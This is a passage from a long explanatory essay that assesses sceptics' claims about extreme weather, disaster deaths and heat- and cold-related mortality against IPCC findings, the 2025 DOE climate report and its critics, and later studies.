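| The same | Western US | 1899–2024 | Recent increase |
| Days of at least 95°F (35°C) | Nine US regions | 1899–2024 | Up in three western regions, down in the other six |
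| Spells of at least two unusually warm, humid nights | 50 large US cities | 1960s–2020s | Up from two a year to six |
| Hot extremes of various kinds | Most of the world's land | Since the 1950s | More frequent and more intense |

Both popular starting points bias the trend. The 1930s were the Dust Bowl years, when drought and poor farming practices dried out the Great Plains and made summers there exceptionally hot, so a trend that starts then will almost certainly point down. Christy and colleagues note that the 1960s were the coldest decade since the 1910s, so a trend that starts then will point up. They also object that growing cities trap heat at night, which inflates a measure based on urban nights. Both objections are reasonable, though people in those cities still experience the hotter nights.

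Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, the main scientific reply to the Department of Energy report. The review calls the report's emphasis on the Dust Bowl cherry-picking. That is unfair as a criticism of the dates, since the report uses the whole record back to 1899, but the objection to relying on the contiguous United States is a good one. The area covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface, and natural swings over so small an area can hide global warming or be mistaken for it for decades.

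Temperature records from the same stations also show a clear sign of warming. About 25% of all daily heat records fell in the last quarter of the period, as expected in an unchanging climate, but only 13% of cold records did. Relative to chance, recent heat records have been nearly twice as common as cold ones. Christy and colleagues conclude that the American climate has become milder. Dessler and Kopp take the surplus of heat records over cold ones as evidence of human influence. Both conclusions can be true because the country has lost much of its extreme cold without yet matching the daytime heat of the 1930s.

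Koonin's claim is about right for daytime heat in the contiguous United States as a whole, but it can't be generalized to the rest of the world. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC found it virtually certain that extreme heat has become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s, and it had high confidence that human influence is the main cause.

### Hurricanes

In the same video, Koonin said that hurricane activity is no different from a century ago. If "activity" means the number of storms, the evidence supports him. Christy and colleagues find no significant trend in the number of hurricanes hitting the US coast since 1920, and the IPCC has low confidence in any long-term trend in the global total.

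But failing to find a trend in such a short record is weak evidence that none exists. Emanuel (2025), in *Critique of Chapter 6 "Extreme Weather" in the DOE review*, tested this by creating 10,000 artificial records for 1920–2024. Each averaged 2.2 landfalls a year, with random variation and a built-in rise of 20% over the period. Only about 12% of the records showed a statistically significant increase. Even with a built-in rise of 50%, only 40% did.

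Emanuel adds that scientists never agreed that warming would bring more hurricanes, so Koonin and his co-authors spend much of their effort refuting a prediction the field did not make. But theory predicted stronger hurricanes, heavier rain and faster intensification. The IPCC judges it likely that the share of hurricanes reaching Category 3 or above has grown over the past four decades, and one satellite study found a 25% increase in that share between 1979 and 2017. The IPCC also judges that rapid intensification has likely become more common, and has high confidence that human-caused warming increases hurricane rainfall. Koonin and his co-authors quote the finding about strong storms but leave out those about rapid intensification and rainfall.

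The trend in Atlantic hurricanes also depends on the start date. Every measure of Atlantic hurricane activity has risen significantly since 1970, but 1971 to 1994 was unusually quiet, and the 1950s and 1960s were about as busy as recent decades. Christy and colleagues attribute the lull to a natural cycle in the ocean. Emanuel cites newer research that attributes it to sulphur pollution, which cooled the Atlantic directly and dried out parts of Africa, sending more sun-blocking dust over the ocean. If the newer research is right, part of the increase since 1970 is a recovery from pollution. That would still be a human influence, but it would make the effect of greenhouse gases on Atlantic storms look larger than it is.

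Koonin is right about the number of hurricanes but wrong to extend the point to hurricane activity in general. Nobody can properly compare the strength of the world's hurricanes today with their strength a century ago, because satellites have covered all the oceans only since about 1980.

### Floods and heavy rain

Koonin treats a lack of evidence as proof of no change when he states that floods have not increased across the globe in more than seventy years. The IPCC has low confidence in any global trend in peak river flow. Records are sparse, and peak flows have risen in some rivers and fallen in others. Whether a downpour causes a flood also depends on snowmelt, dams and how wet the ground already is.

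The claim is wrong for other kinds of flooding. Mark Richardson, a researcher at Colorado State University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Science Feedback that Koonin had ignored coastal and flash floods. The IPCC reports that high-tide flooding at tide gauges around the world increased by a median of 165% between 1960–80 and 1995–2014. It also has high confidence that heavy rain has become more frequent and intense since the 1950s over most land with enough data.

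Christy and colleagues dispute that heavy rain is increasing in the United States. They examined long records from 80 stations on the Pacific coast, in the Southeast and in the Northeast, and found no significant regional trend in the heaviest daily rainfall. They also show that comparisons between short periods can be unreliable. An earlier study had reported that storms dropping more than six inches (15 cm) in a day rose by 317% in and around the Northeast between 1979–96 and 1997–2014, from 6 storms to 25 across 58 stations. In Christy and colleagues' own data, heavy storms became less frequent again after 2014. In San Francisco, the records for rain over 3, 5 and 14 days all date from 2023 if the data start in 1895, but from the 1860s if they start in 1850.

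These are useful warnings about short records. Dessler and Kopp reply that the group used a limited sample of stations and measures, and a small sample makes a real trend easy to miss, as it does with hurricane landfalls. Drawing on many more stations, the IPCC finds it very likely that extreme rain has increased in North America since the 1950s.

### Greenland's ice

Koonin also says that Greenland's ice sheet is shrinking no faster than it was eighty years ago. Science Feedback responds that the average yearly loss in 2003–2010 was about 2.5 times the average for 1900–2003. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, adds that the present rate of loss is comparable to or greater than any in the past 12,000 years.

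The first figure does not quite refute Koonin, because a century-long average can hide a decade of fast melting, and Greenland was unusually warm in the 1920s and 1930s. But comparing the present with that warm spell does little to explain why the ice is melting now. The IPCC finds it very likely that human influence has contributed to the surface melting of the past two decades. Koonin's claim is misleading even on the most generous reading, and wrong if he means that ice loss has not sped up over the long run.

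### Drought and wildfire

Lomborg's 2020 article relied on the IPCC's fifth assessment, which reported low confidence in any worldwide trend in drought. The sixth assessment distinguishes several kinds of drought. Droughts defined by low rainfall have increased in only a few regions, but those defined by dry soil and stressed plants have increased in parts of every continent, with medium confidence, partly because warmer air draws more water out of the ground.

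Dessler and Kopp accuse the Department of Energy group of considering only rainfall. Most of the group's evidence is indeed about rainfall, such as the finding that the share of the United States that is very dry has barely changed since 1895. But the group also cites a satellite-based study that found no worldwide increase in the area or intensity of drought since the 1980s. Lomborg is still right about rainfall, but the evidence on soil moisture has shifted against him, though not decisively.

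On wildfires, Lomborg notes that about 3% of the world's land burned each year in the early 2000s and only 2.2% in 2022. The decline is real, and Christy and colleagues show the same downward trend in satellite data for 2001–2018. But much of it, like the similar decline Shellenberger cites, happened because farmers set fewer fires, mostly on grassland and savanna. These figures also measure only area, so a hectare of burning savanna counts the same as a hectare of burning suburb.

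The total area burned can therefore fall while the most dangerous fires get worse. Christy and colleagues acknowledge evidence that fires have become more intense in some regions, and that fire caused a net loss of forest worldwide between 2001 and 2019. In the United States, the area burned grew until about 2007. They stress that a century of putting out every fire has let fuel build up in American forests, and this is a large part of the explanation. Dessler and Kopp object that the group ignores the weather, and that warming has also brought longer fire seasons and drier fuel. The IPCC has medium confidence that weather favourable to fire has become more common in the United States, southern Europe, northern Eurasia and Australia. Lomborg is right about the area burned, but that doesn't show that climate change has no effect on fires.

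### Shellenberger's sentence about disasters

Shellenberger makes the broadest claim, that climate change "is not making natural disasters worse". As a statement about physical hazards, it is wrong. The evidence on heat is enough to refute it, and the evidence on heavy rain and coastal flooding also counts against it. The claim would be easier to defend if he had qualified it with "most", as Koonin does. Shellenberger defends it by defining disasters by deaths and damage rather than wind speeds or temperatures, and the record of deaths gives him a much stronger case.

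### The Department of Energy review

In March 2025 Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary and a former gas executive, assembled five researchers known for their doubts about mainstream climate science. They were Koonin; John Christy and Roy Spencer, who produce a satellite temperature record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Judith Curry, a climatologist formerly at the Georgia Institute of Technology; and the Canadian economist Ross McKitrick. Wright wanted to counter media coverage he considered exaggerated. In his foreword to their report, he calls climate change "a challenge" and "not a catastrophe".

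The five began work in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. They insisted that the government not edit the report, and they say it didn't. They say in the preface that they chose topics which recent assessments had played down or left out, so the report is better read as a case for one side than as a balanced survey. The department published it on 29 July.

Its main finding on extreme weather is that most types show no significant long-term trend in the United States. The authors also report that the number of strong and violent tornadoes has fallen by about half since 1950. Emanuel objects that they apply a double standard, dismissing a rise in weak tornadoes as the result of better reporting but accepting the fall in violent ones, even though methods of estimating tornado winds changed over the same period.

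*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, the 2025 Department of Energy report that Koonin co-wrote, accepts that global sea level has risen about 20 cm since 1900. It emphasises that sinking land accounts for roughly three-quarters of the rise measured at Galveston in Texas and Grand Isle in Louisiana, and it finds "no obvious acceleration" in US tide gauges. Sinking land is an important cause of local flooding, but the claim about acceleration is weak. Dessler and Kopp point out that Koonin and his co-authors ran no statistical test, and that published analyses do find acceleration, both at many individual gauges and across the contiguous United States. They report that the global rate rose from about 2 mm a year in 1992 to 4.6 mm in 2024.

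The group's most serious mistake was to misread a table in the IPCC's sixth assessment. It concluded from the table that scientists cannot currently attribute changes in most types of extreme weather to human influence. Skeptical Science's *Is this the most embarrassing error* explains that the table is about "emergence", the point at which a change clearly exceeds natural variation. Human influence can be real and measurable before then, just as a loaded die can favour sixes long before the players are sure of it. The IPCC covers attribution elsewhere, mainly in its chapter on extremes.

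### The scientists' reply and the authors' response

More than 85 scientists contributed to Dessler and Kopp's review, which runs to over 400 pages. They wrote it within the 30 days allowed for public comment and admit that it must contain errors of its own. Apart from the disputes over data, they complain that the department made no attempt to balance the group's views and that five people could not cover so many fields competently. Nearly 11% of the report's citations are to its own authors' work, compared with 2.4% on average in the IPCC's latest volume on physical science.

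On 17 September 2025, the American National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a separate assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*. It reviewed the evidence gathered since 2009 and found it "beyond scientific dispute" that greenhouse gases harm Americans' health and welfare. The Academies were not asked to consider whether climate change would be catastrophic, and the assessment made no finding on that question.

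Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, responded that climate scientists and their professional societies had produced "a lot of whining and posturing" and very little serious criticism. Her response does not answer the specific objections about sea level, hurricane rain and the IPCC's table. Roger Pielke Jr., in *Science is Not Team Sport*, praised Dessler and Kopp's team for working fast but argued that the two documents together show how not to carry out a scientific assessment.

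### The lawsuit, the endangerment finding and the national assessment

US law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to work in public. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025, arguing that Wright had broken these rules. The Department of Energy disbanded the Climate Working Group soon afterwards. In emails that became public, Koonin suggested that the group publish the version it had sent to the department's internal reviewers, then wondered whether this would reveal "too much of how the sausage was made" (Climate Working Group, 2025). A federal court later found that the department had violated transparency law, but it did not rule on whether the group's science was right. The report was still on the department's website in May 2026.

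The report mattered because, as Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) noted, it helped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) justify its proposal to repeal a formal finding from 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding gave the EPA the legal basis for regulating emissions from cars and power plants. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026. By then, according to a motion filed by the repeal's opponents, the agency "purported to eschew reliance" on the report and had substituted its own new analysis. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a blog post in favour of the repeal, quotes the motion at length.

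About twenty states and several large cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 29 July 2026 they asked the judges to pause the case for 30 days so the EPA could redo its new analysis. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

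The group's criticism of the 2023 Fifth National Climate Assessment has also persisted after the group disbanded. In a draft critique from July 2025, the Climate Working Group (2025) called the assessment's picture of risk "excessively dire" and advised against using the assessment to make policy. The administration took the assessment offline that summer. On 25 August 2026 it proposed an amendment that would weaken the assessment's role in federal planning (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, 2026). The amendment mainly concerns the use of very high emissions scenarios, and the public had until 9 September to comment (Climate.us, *Climate experts respond to the government's plan*, 2026).

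Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agrees with the administration that RCP8.5 and its successor are not central forecasts. But Kopp asks the government to withdraw the amendment, noting that the assessment already labels these scenarios "Very High". Kopp argues that the amendment treats unlikely outcomes as irrelevant to policy, whereas engineers who design flood defences and regulators who test banks routinely plan for events they don't expect.

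### From past trends to future catastrophe

Emanuel distinguishes between detecting a signal and assessing a risk. Physicists searching for gravitational waves could demand near certainty before announcing a discovery, because waiting would harm nobody. People facing a possible danger have to act on weaker evidence.

Emanuel's hurricane test shows how weak the evidence from a missing trend can be. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that US landfalls have risen by 20% since 1920 and that they have not risen at all. They check the record and find no significant trend. If the rise were real, the test would miss it 88% of the time. If there were no rise, the test would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time. So:

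chance that the rise is real = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.95) = 48%

The search lowers their estimate from 50% to 48%. For a rise of 50%, which is easier to detect, the estimate would be 39%. The lack of trends that Koonin points to is therefore some evidence against very large changes in rare events, but almost none against moderate ones.

Even a perfect record would show only the effects of up to 1.4°C of warming, and rare extremes can multiply quickly as the average shifts. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and a dangerous summer is at least three standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) above the old average. Such a summer comes about once in 740 years. If the average rises by one standard deviation, it comes about once in 44 years, and after a rise of two, about once in 6 years. Someone who looked for a trend early on would probably have seen no dangerous summers.

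Strong trends don't prove that climate change is an existential catastrophe either. Heat waves have clearly become worse across most of the world, yet none has come close to destroying a state, let alone civilisation. Anyone who argues that worse weather will lead to extinction or permanent collapse has to show that societies would fail to cope and then fail to recover, and temperature records aren't enough to establish that. The weather data are good evidence against the claim that the collapse has already begun, but they do little to rebut someone like Kemp, who worries about how societies would respond to a much hotter world than the one in the records.

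## Deaths from disasters, heat and cold

Records of deaths from weather support Lomborg, Koonin and Shellenberger much better than records of the weather itself, which support them only partly. Lomborg estimates that the average person's yearly risk of dying from floods, droughts, storms, wildfires or extreme temperatures has fallen by 99% since the 1920s. He also argues that warming saves lives on balance, because cold kills far more people than heat. Disaster deaths have indeed fallen, though a handful of famines account for most of the decline. His claim that warming saves lives on balance is plausible for the past twenty years but doubtful for the rest of the century.

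### A century of disaster deaths

Lomborg's figures come from EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has kept since 1988. The database covers events back to 1900. The centre adds an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. It gets its data from UN agencies, aid organisations, insurers and the press.

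The database lists 38.6 million deaths from 1900 to 2019. Lomborg excludes the 39% caused by epidemics and by the Soviet famine of 1932, which he regards as political. Of the remaining 23.4 million, droughts caused half, floods 30%, earthquakes 11% and storms 6%. He then separates the weather disasters from earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes, and averages the deaths over each decade because the toll varies widely from year to year. He calls the weather disasters "climate-related" whether or not climate change contributed to them.

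Climate-related disasters killed almost 500,000 people a year in the 1920s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, a fall of 96%. The world's population quadrupled in that time, so the risk to each person fell by 99%. Over seventy years, a person's chance of dying in such a disaster would be about 1 in 60 at the 1920s level of risk and about 1 in 5,500 at the 2010s level. The risk from earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes also fell, by 85%.

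In the 2024 essay, Lomborg updates the series and reports fewer than 10,000 deaths a year in the 2020s. This version covers droughts, floods, storms and wildfires but not extreme temperatures, which the 2020 article included.

### The famines of the 1920s

EM-DAT attributes 3 million deaths to the Chinese drought of 1928–30, 1.2 million to the Soviet drought of 1921 and 500,000 to a drought in China in 1920. These three droughts account for almost the entire toll for the 1920s. Flood deaths are also concentrated, with the Chinese floods of 1931 accounting for more than half of those recorded since 1900. Lomborg's 99% decline therefore mostly reflects how rare mass famine has become, and is much weaker evidence on whether an ordinary storm or flood is now less deadly.

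The famines also had political causes. The Soviet famine of 1921 followed a civil war in which the government seized grain from the peasants, and rival armies were fighting over much of China in the 1920s. Lomborg leaves out the famine of 1932 as political but keeps the one of 1921, though it's hard to see a clear distinction between them.

Deaths missing from the early records, however, probably make the fall in deaths look smaller than it was. Lomborg notes that EM-DAT lists 3 million deaths for the Chinese famine of 1928–30, while another dataset lists 5.5 to 10 million. Overall, EM-DAT records about a third of the drought deaths that famine historians count, and only an eighth for the 1910s, which is why Lomborg starts in 1920.

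Lomborg attributes the fall in disaster deaths to higher living standards, less poverty, better warnings and more trade, which brings in food when a local harvest fails. The fall is good evidence that societies can protect themselves, and it fits Shellenberger's argument that poverty is the main cause of these deaths. But a few disasters account for most of the deaths on record, so several decades with few deaths are little evidence about the next one. One famine on the scale of 1928–30 would add 300,000 deaths a year to the average for its decade.

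### Falling vulnerability and rising hazards

A 2019 study of floods, flash floods, coastal floods, heat, cold, drought and wind provides better evidence on ordinary disasters. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen divided deaths by the number of people exposed to each event, so population growth does not distort the result. Between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, this death rate fell 6.5-fold on average, halving about every ten years. According to Lomborg, the improvement ranged from twofold for floods to sixteenfold for flash floods.

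Their method treats the death toll as a product of three things:

deaths = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the physical event, exposure is the number of people in its way, and vulnerability is the share of those people who die. Suppose vulnerability falls 100-fold while the hazard doubles and exposure stays the same. Deaths then fall 50-fold, to 2 ÷ 100 of what they were, even though the weather has become twice as dangerous. A lower death toll therefore doesn't show that the weather has become calmer. Half of the remaining deaths would not have happened if the hazard had stayed the same.

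The fall in deaths therefore can't support Shellenberger's statement that climate change is not making disasters worse, but it does show that protection has improved much faster than any hazard has grown. Lomborg accepts this distinction, writing that without climate change deaths and costs "might have declined even faster".

Vulnerability is unlikely to keep halving every decade everywhere. Formetta and Feyen found that it falls fastest as poor countries begin to get richer, and more slowly after that. If it did keep halving for fifty years, it would fall 32-fold, and a doubled hazard would hardly matter. But once a country has good warnings, solid houses and decent hospitals, a doubled hazard could roughly double deaths, though from a much lower starting point.

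### Losses in money

Disaster damage in dollars has risen steeply, partly because there is more to destroy. Lomborg calls this the "expanding bull's-eye" effect, because a growing target is hit by more arrows even if the archer shoots no more often. The hurricane that struck Miami in 1926, when about 100,000 people lived there, did $1.3 billion of damage in today's money. Lomborg cites a calculation that the same storm on the same path would now do $254 billion of damage, nearly 200 times as much.

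The effect also explains most of the rise in the number of American weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars, a widely cited statistic. Adjusted for inflation, the number rose from about three a year in the early 1980s to about fifteen in the late 2010s. When Lomborg raised the threshold each year in line with the size of the economy, the upward trend was no longer statistically significant.

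Lomborg uses data from the insurer Munich Re to measure global weather losses as a share of economic output. His trend line falls from 0.26% in 1990 to 0.19% in 2018. The note under the graph says that the decline is not statistically significant, but the article's summary says, without that caveat, that costs have declined by 26%. His data support the weaker claim that losses have not grown faster than the economy.

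Disaster losses could remain a steady share of output even if the weather were getting worse, because flood walls and stricter building codes also reduce losses. Measuring losses in dollars also gives little weight to the poor, because a family that loses everything may add only a few hundred dollars to the total.

### The heat deaths that databases miss

Heat mostly kills people whose hearts, lungs or kidneys are already weak, and doctors often record only the illness on the death certificate. Particle.news' *Study Finds 69,000 U.S. Deaths Linked to Temperature Extremes Since 1999* summarises a study that found heat or cold listed on 69,256 American death certificates from 1999 to 2024. Heat caused 35% of those deaths, or about 930 a year. The preprint *Temperature and Emergency Department Visits* cites a statistical estimate of about 10,000 heat deaths a year in the United States between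 1997 and 2006, more than ten times as many.

The same preprint gives about 61,000 excess deaths for the European heatwave of 2022. That is six times Lomborg's yearly figure for all the world's droughts, floods, storms and wildfires in the 2020s, so the omission of heat from his newer series matters a good deal. But even if heat killed 61,000 people every year and we added them all to his total, it would still be about 85% lower than in the 1920s. That comparison would also understate the decline, because nobody made such estimates for the heatwaves of the 1920s.

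### How researchers count deaths from heat and cold

Since death certificates miss so many deaths, researchers use statistics instead. They compare a city's daily deaths with the temperature on that day and over the preceding days or weeks, adjusting for the time of year. Dessler (2026) explains that the relationship is usually a U-shaped curve, with deaths rising when it gets colder or hotter than some comfortable middle. The risk of death is lowest at the bottom of the U, called the minimum mortality temperature, which is 18.8°C in London.

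Researchers then attribute deaths on every other day to temperature with a simple formula:

deaths due to temperature = deaths that day × (1 − 1 ÷ relative risk)

The relative risk is the risk of death at a given day's temperature divided by the risk at the minimum mortality temperature, where the risk is lowest. If the relative risk is 1.1 and 110 people died that day, the formula attributes 10 of those deaths to temperature. They count as cold deaths if the day was colder than the minimum mortality temperature and as heat deaths if it was hotter. A mild October day in London at 13°C therefore adds to the count of cold deaths, even if nobody froze to death.

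The method is quick because it needs only temperature readings and a curve relating temperature to deaths. O'Neill (2026), in *Does climate change save more people than it kills?*, recalls that researchers estimated 2,700 deaths from the heatwaves of May and June 2026 just after they ended. Such estimates can also confuse readers. Dessler points out that readers of a headline about 62,000 heat deaths in Europe can't tell whether it means deaths from extreme heat, deaths caused by climate change, or deaths beyond those of a normal summer.

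### Lomborg's case that warming saves lives

Qi Zhao and colleagues published the main global estimate of deaths from heat and cold in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in 2021. They fitted curves relating temperature to deaths for 750 places in 43 countries and used them to estimate deaths everywhere else. For 2000–2019, they found about 4.6 million deaths a year from cold and 490,000 from heat, together 9.4% of all deaths. The heat deaths alone roughly equal the yearly deaths from all weather disasters in the 1920s, when the world had about a quarter as many people.

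Over those two decades, cold's share of all deaths fell by 0.51 percentage points and heat's share rose by 0.21. Lomborg converts this into 283,000 fewer cold deaths and 116,000 more heat deaths each year, a net reduction of about 166,000. Heat's share changed more in proportional terms, however, growing by roughly a quarter while cold's shrank by about 6%.

Antonio Gasparrini, a biostatistician in London and one of Zhao's co-authors, thinks Lomborg has misread this research. Quoted in Science Feedback's *Global warming contributes to increased heat-related mortality*, he says that an earlier study of his, which Lomborg had also used, did not compare deaths with and without climate change. A large number of cold deaths today does not show how many of them warming would prevent. Replying to another of Lomborg's articles, Science Feedback says that the effect of warming depends on how strongly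 the risk of death responds to a change in temperature, and that the response appears to be greater for heat.

Lomborg's newest paper, *Informative Climate Change Analysis Needs to Account for Both Heat and Cold Deaths*, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2026, answers part of this objection by comparing deaths with and without warming. It responds to *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled*, a rapid study of the summer of 2025 by a team from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). LSHTM's *Climate change-driven summer heat caused 16,500 additional deaths across Europe* (2025) attributes 68% of the estimated 24,400 heat deaths in those cities to climate change. Without warming there would have been about 7,900.

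Lomborg extended the calculation to the whole year. Rotter (2026) reports in *Lomborg Finds 10,300 Fewer Net Temperature Deaths in Europe's Cities in 2025* that Lomborg used the study's own data and found that warming had caused about 17,400 heat deaths and prevented about 27,800 cold deaths. For London alone, Nilsson (2026), in *Dödar kyla eller värme flest?* ("Does cold or heat kill more?"), gives Lomborg's figures as 284 more heat deaths and 1,101 fewer cold deaths.

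This is a strong point, because anyone who uses the curves to attribute 16,500 deaths to warming can't consistently ignore the cold side of the same curves. A study of summer heat can still help a hospital prepare for July, but it can't show how warming affects deaths over a full year.

### Why most cold deaths fall on mild days

A 2025 comment in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, which Nilsson summarises, argues that comparing total deaths from heat and cold is misleading. Cold deaths are more numerous largely because far more days are below the minimum mortality temperature than above it. In Barcelona, the risk of dying from heart disease rose by 50% on the coldest day and by 250% on the hottest.

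In a hypothetical city where 100 people die on a day at the ideal temperature, 300 cool days that each raise the risk by 5% would add 1,500 deaths over the year. Five days of extreme heat that each raise it by 50% would add only 250, although each hot day would add ten times as many deaths as a cool one. The American death certificates also suggest that extreme cold kills fewer people than the totals imply. They record fewer than two cold deaths for every heat death, compared with more than nine in Zhao's global estimate.

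None of this refutes Lomborg, because if the temperature caused a death on a cool day, a warmer climate could have prevented it. The more serious doubt is whether the cold caused these deaths. Bertil Forsberg, a Swedish professor of environmental medicine whom Nilsson quotes, says that deaths in cold periods are generally linked to influenza and other respiratory viruses. These spread every winter, even a slightly milder one. Researchers adjust for the season, but the effect of a cold week is difficult to separate from that of the flu season around it. Heat deaths follow a heatwave within days, so their cause is easier to establish.

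Zhao's team estimated that sub-Saharan Africa had the highest rate of cold deaths, but it had very few measurements there and had to rely on curves from elsewhere. People in the region can certainly die from relative cold, particularly in poor housing, but an estimate based on so little local data deserves less confidence than one for London.

The number of deaths that warming has prevented is therefore less certain than the number it has caused. Lomborg may still be right that warming has so far prevented more deaths than it has caused, at least in cool countries, but he is wrong to present 166,000 lives saved each year as a count rather than an estimate.

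### Which way the balance will move

Warming can reduce deaths at first and increase them later. Suppose a city has 300 days a year below its minimum mortality temperature and 65 above it, and each degree below adds one death a day while each degree above adds four. One degree of warming prevents 300 deaths and causes 260, so 40 fewer people die. But the warming also moves some days from below that temperature to above it. If it moves 20, the next degree prevents 280 deaths and causes 340, so 60 more people die.

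The real curve also gets steeper at high temperatures. The *Lancet Planetary Health* comment reports that Spain had three times as many days of extreme heat in the summer of 2022 as in the summers of 2018–2020, and almost five times as many heat deaths.

A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*, made projections for the same 854 cities. Unless people adapt to heat, heat deaths rise by more than cold deaths fall in every scenario it considered. In the worst one, net deaths from climate change reach 2.3 million by the end of the century, with a range of 0.3 to 4.8 million. Halving people's sensitivity to heat would not reverse the result in that scenario, although deaths would fall slightly in northern Europe.

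That headline number depends on the SSP3-7.0 scenario, which is hotter than the highest scenario adopted in 2026. It equals about 28,000 deaths a year, less than three times the net number of lives that Lomborg says warming saved in 2025. But the finding that warming eventually causes more deaths than it prevents does not depend on the hottest scenario. Lomborg's result for a single year is no reason to expect the benefit to continue.

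The United States may be different. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, estimated in September 2026 that modest warming would prevent about 2.5 million temperature-related deaths by 2075 among people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. These figures are from Natural News' *CBO report* (2026). Natural News is unreliable, but Watts Up With That?'s *Just the News Is Right* (2026) also reports that the office expects millions fewer deaths, because there will be fewer very cold days. Most of the fall in deaths would be in hot regions, where residents would also adapt by using more air conditioning. Emergency department visits would still rise by 18 million.

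These estimates cover only temperature, but a complete account of how warming affects health would also have to include wildfire smoke and extreme weather. According to a summary by MIT CEEPR, an energy and environment research centre, falling cold deaths have roughly offset rising heat deaths in many parts of the United States, while smoke and extreme weather have sharply increased mortality, especially in the past decade.

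### The Lancet Countdown and ageing

The best-known health figures come from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate change and health. Its 2025 edition put heat deaths at 546,000 a year, with the rate up 23% since the 1990s, according to TPI Media Group. The 2026 edition calls climate change a "global health emergency", according to ABC News' *Climate change is a 'global health emergency' and the harms are accelerating* (2026). It puts heat deaths in 2023, a record-breaking year at the time, at 710,000.

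*Our Health is Suffering Because of Global Warming, Say Lancet* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) dismisses the 710,000 figure as the product of "junk models". But the millions of cold deaths that Lomborg cites also come from models, so readers who reject the method must reject both numbers. Lomborg makes a better objection, that a total for heat alone covers only half of the effect of temperature.

He also argues that ageing explains much of the increase. The share of Europeans over 70 has grown by 78% since 1990, and old people are much more likely to die in the heat. In *Global Warming or Just Getting Old?* (Lomborg 2026), he calculates that Europe's heat-death risk has barely changed after adjusting for age, leaving fewer than 850 additional deaths. Adjusting for age is standard and is the right way to separate the effect of the climate from that of a changing population. But a steady risk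 on a warming continent probably means that people have become better protected while the hazard has grown, as in the calculation for disasters. Hospitals also still have to treat the growing number of old people who are vulnerable to heat.

The same article reports that Europe's age-adjusted cold-death rate has fallen by nearly half since 1990. Two years earlier, Lomborg had called cold deaths an "often stubborn" problem and heat deaths a relatively easy one to solve. If his new figures are right, Europe has made much more progress against cold than against heat.

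### Air conditioning

Lomborg's preferred remedy for heat is air conditioning, along with heat alerts, open swimming pools and cool public buildings. He argued in The Jakarta Post's *On heat deaths, the one-sided climate focus leads us badly astray* (2021) that American heat deaths had halved since 1960 despite more hot days and a larger population. According to Associated Press' *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly* (2026), air conditioning saves more than 5,000 lives a year in the United States. Air conditioning also strains the power grid and adds to warming where the electricity comes from fossil fuels.

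Even rich countries have not fully protected themselves from heat. About nine in ten American homes have air conditioning, yet extreme heat directly killed more than 2,300 people in the United States in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Air Conditioning is Health Infrastructure* (2026). Air conditioning is much less common in European homes. *Climate Death Toll* (Eschenbach, 2026), a sceptical blog post, quotes a CNN headline saying that the summer heat of 2026 killed more than 50,000 people in Europe.

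The larger problem is in hot, poor countries, where hundreds of millions of people have no electricity and many more could not afford to run an air conditioner. Tamma Carleton and colleagues at the Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate researchers, studied death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. Mirova's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* reports their findings that higher incomes make people less sensitive to heat and cold, and that people in hot places are better adapted to heat. Even with this adaptation included, their projections for more than 24,000 regions showed the greatest harm in today's hot, poor places, while many cold places benefited.

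Climate Impact Lab's *Climate change could cause 430,000 more deaths annually by 2050*, which gives a newer estimate, stresses that access to electricity will determine how many of those people can be saved. This supports Lomborg and Shellenberger's argument that poor countries need cheap and plentiful energy. Average incomes are also a poor guide to safety, because the people in most danger may be the last to get cooling. Air conditioning also can't protect farmers or bricklayers who have to work outside.

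### The limits of humid heat

Getting used to heat helps only up to a point. A resting adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin and breath. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body depends on the evaporation of sweat, which slows as the air becomes more humid. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity as the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface.

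In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive many hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Skin is normally at about 35°C, so the body could no longer lose heat, even in the shade with a fan and unlimited water. Researchers at Penn State University later put young, healthy volunteers in a heated chamber and found that their core temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid conditions. The body starts to build up heat at this threshold but does not immediately die, and older people reach it at lower temperatures.

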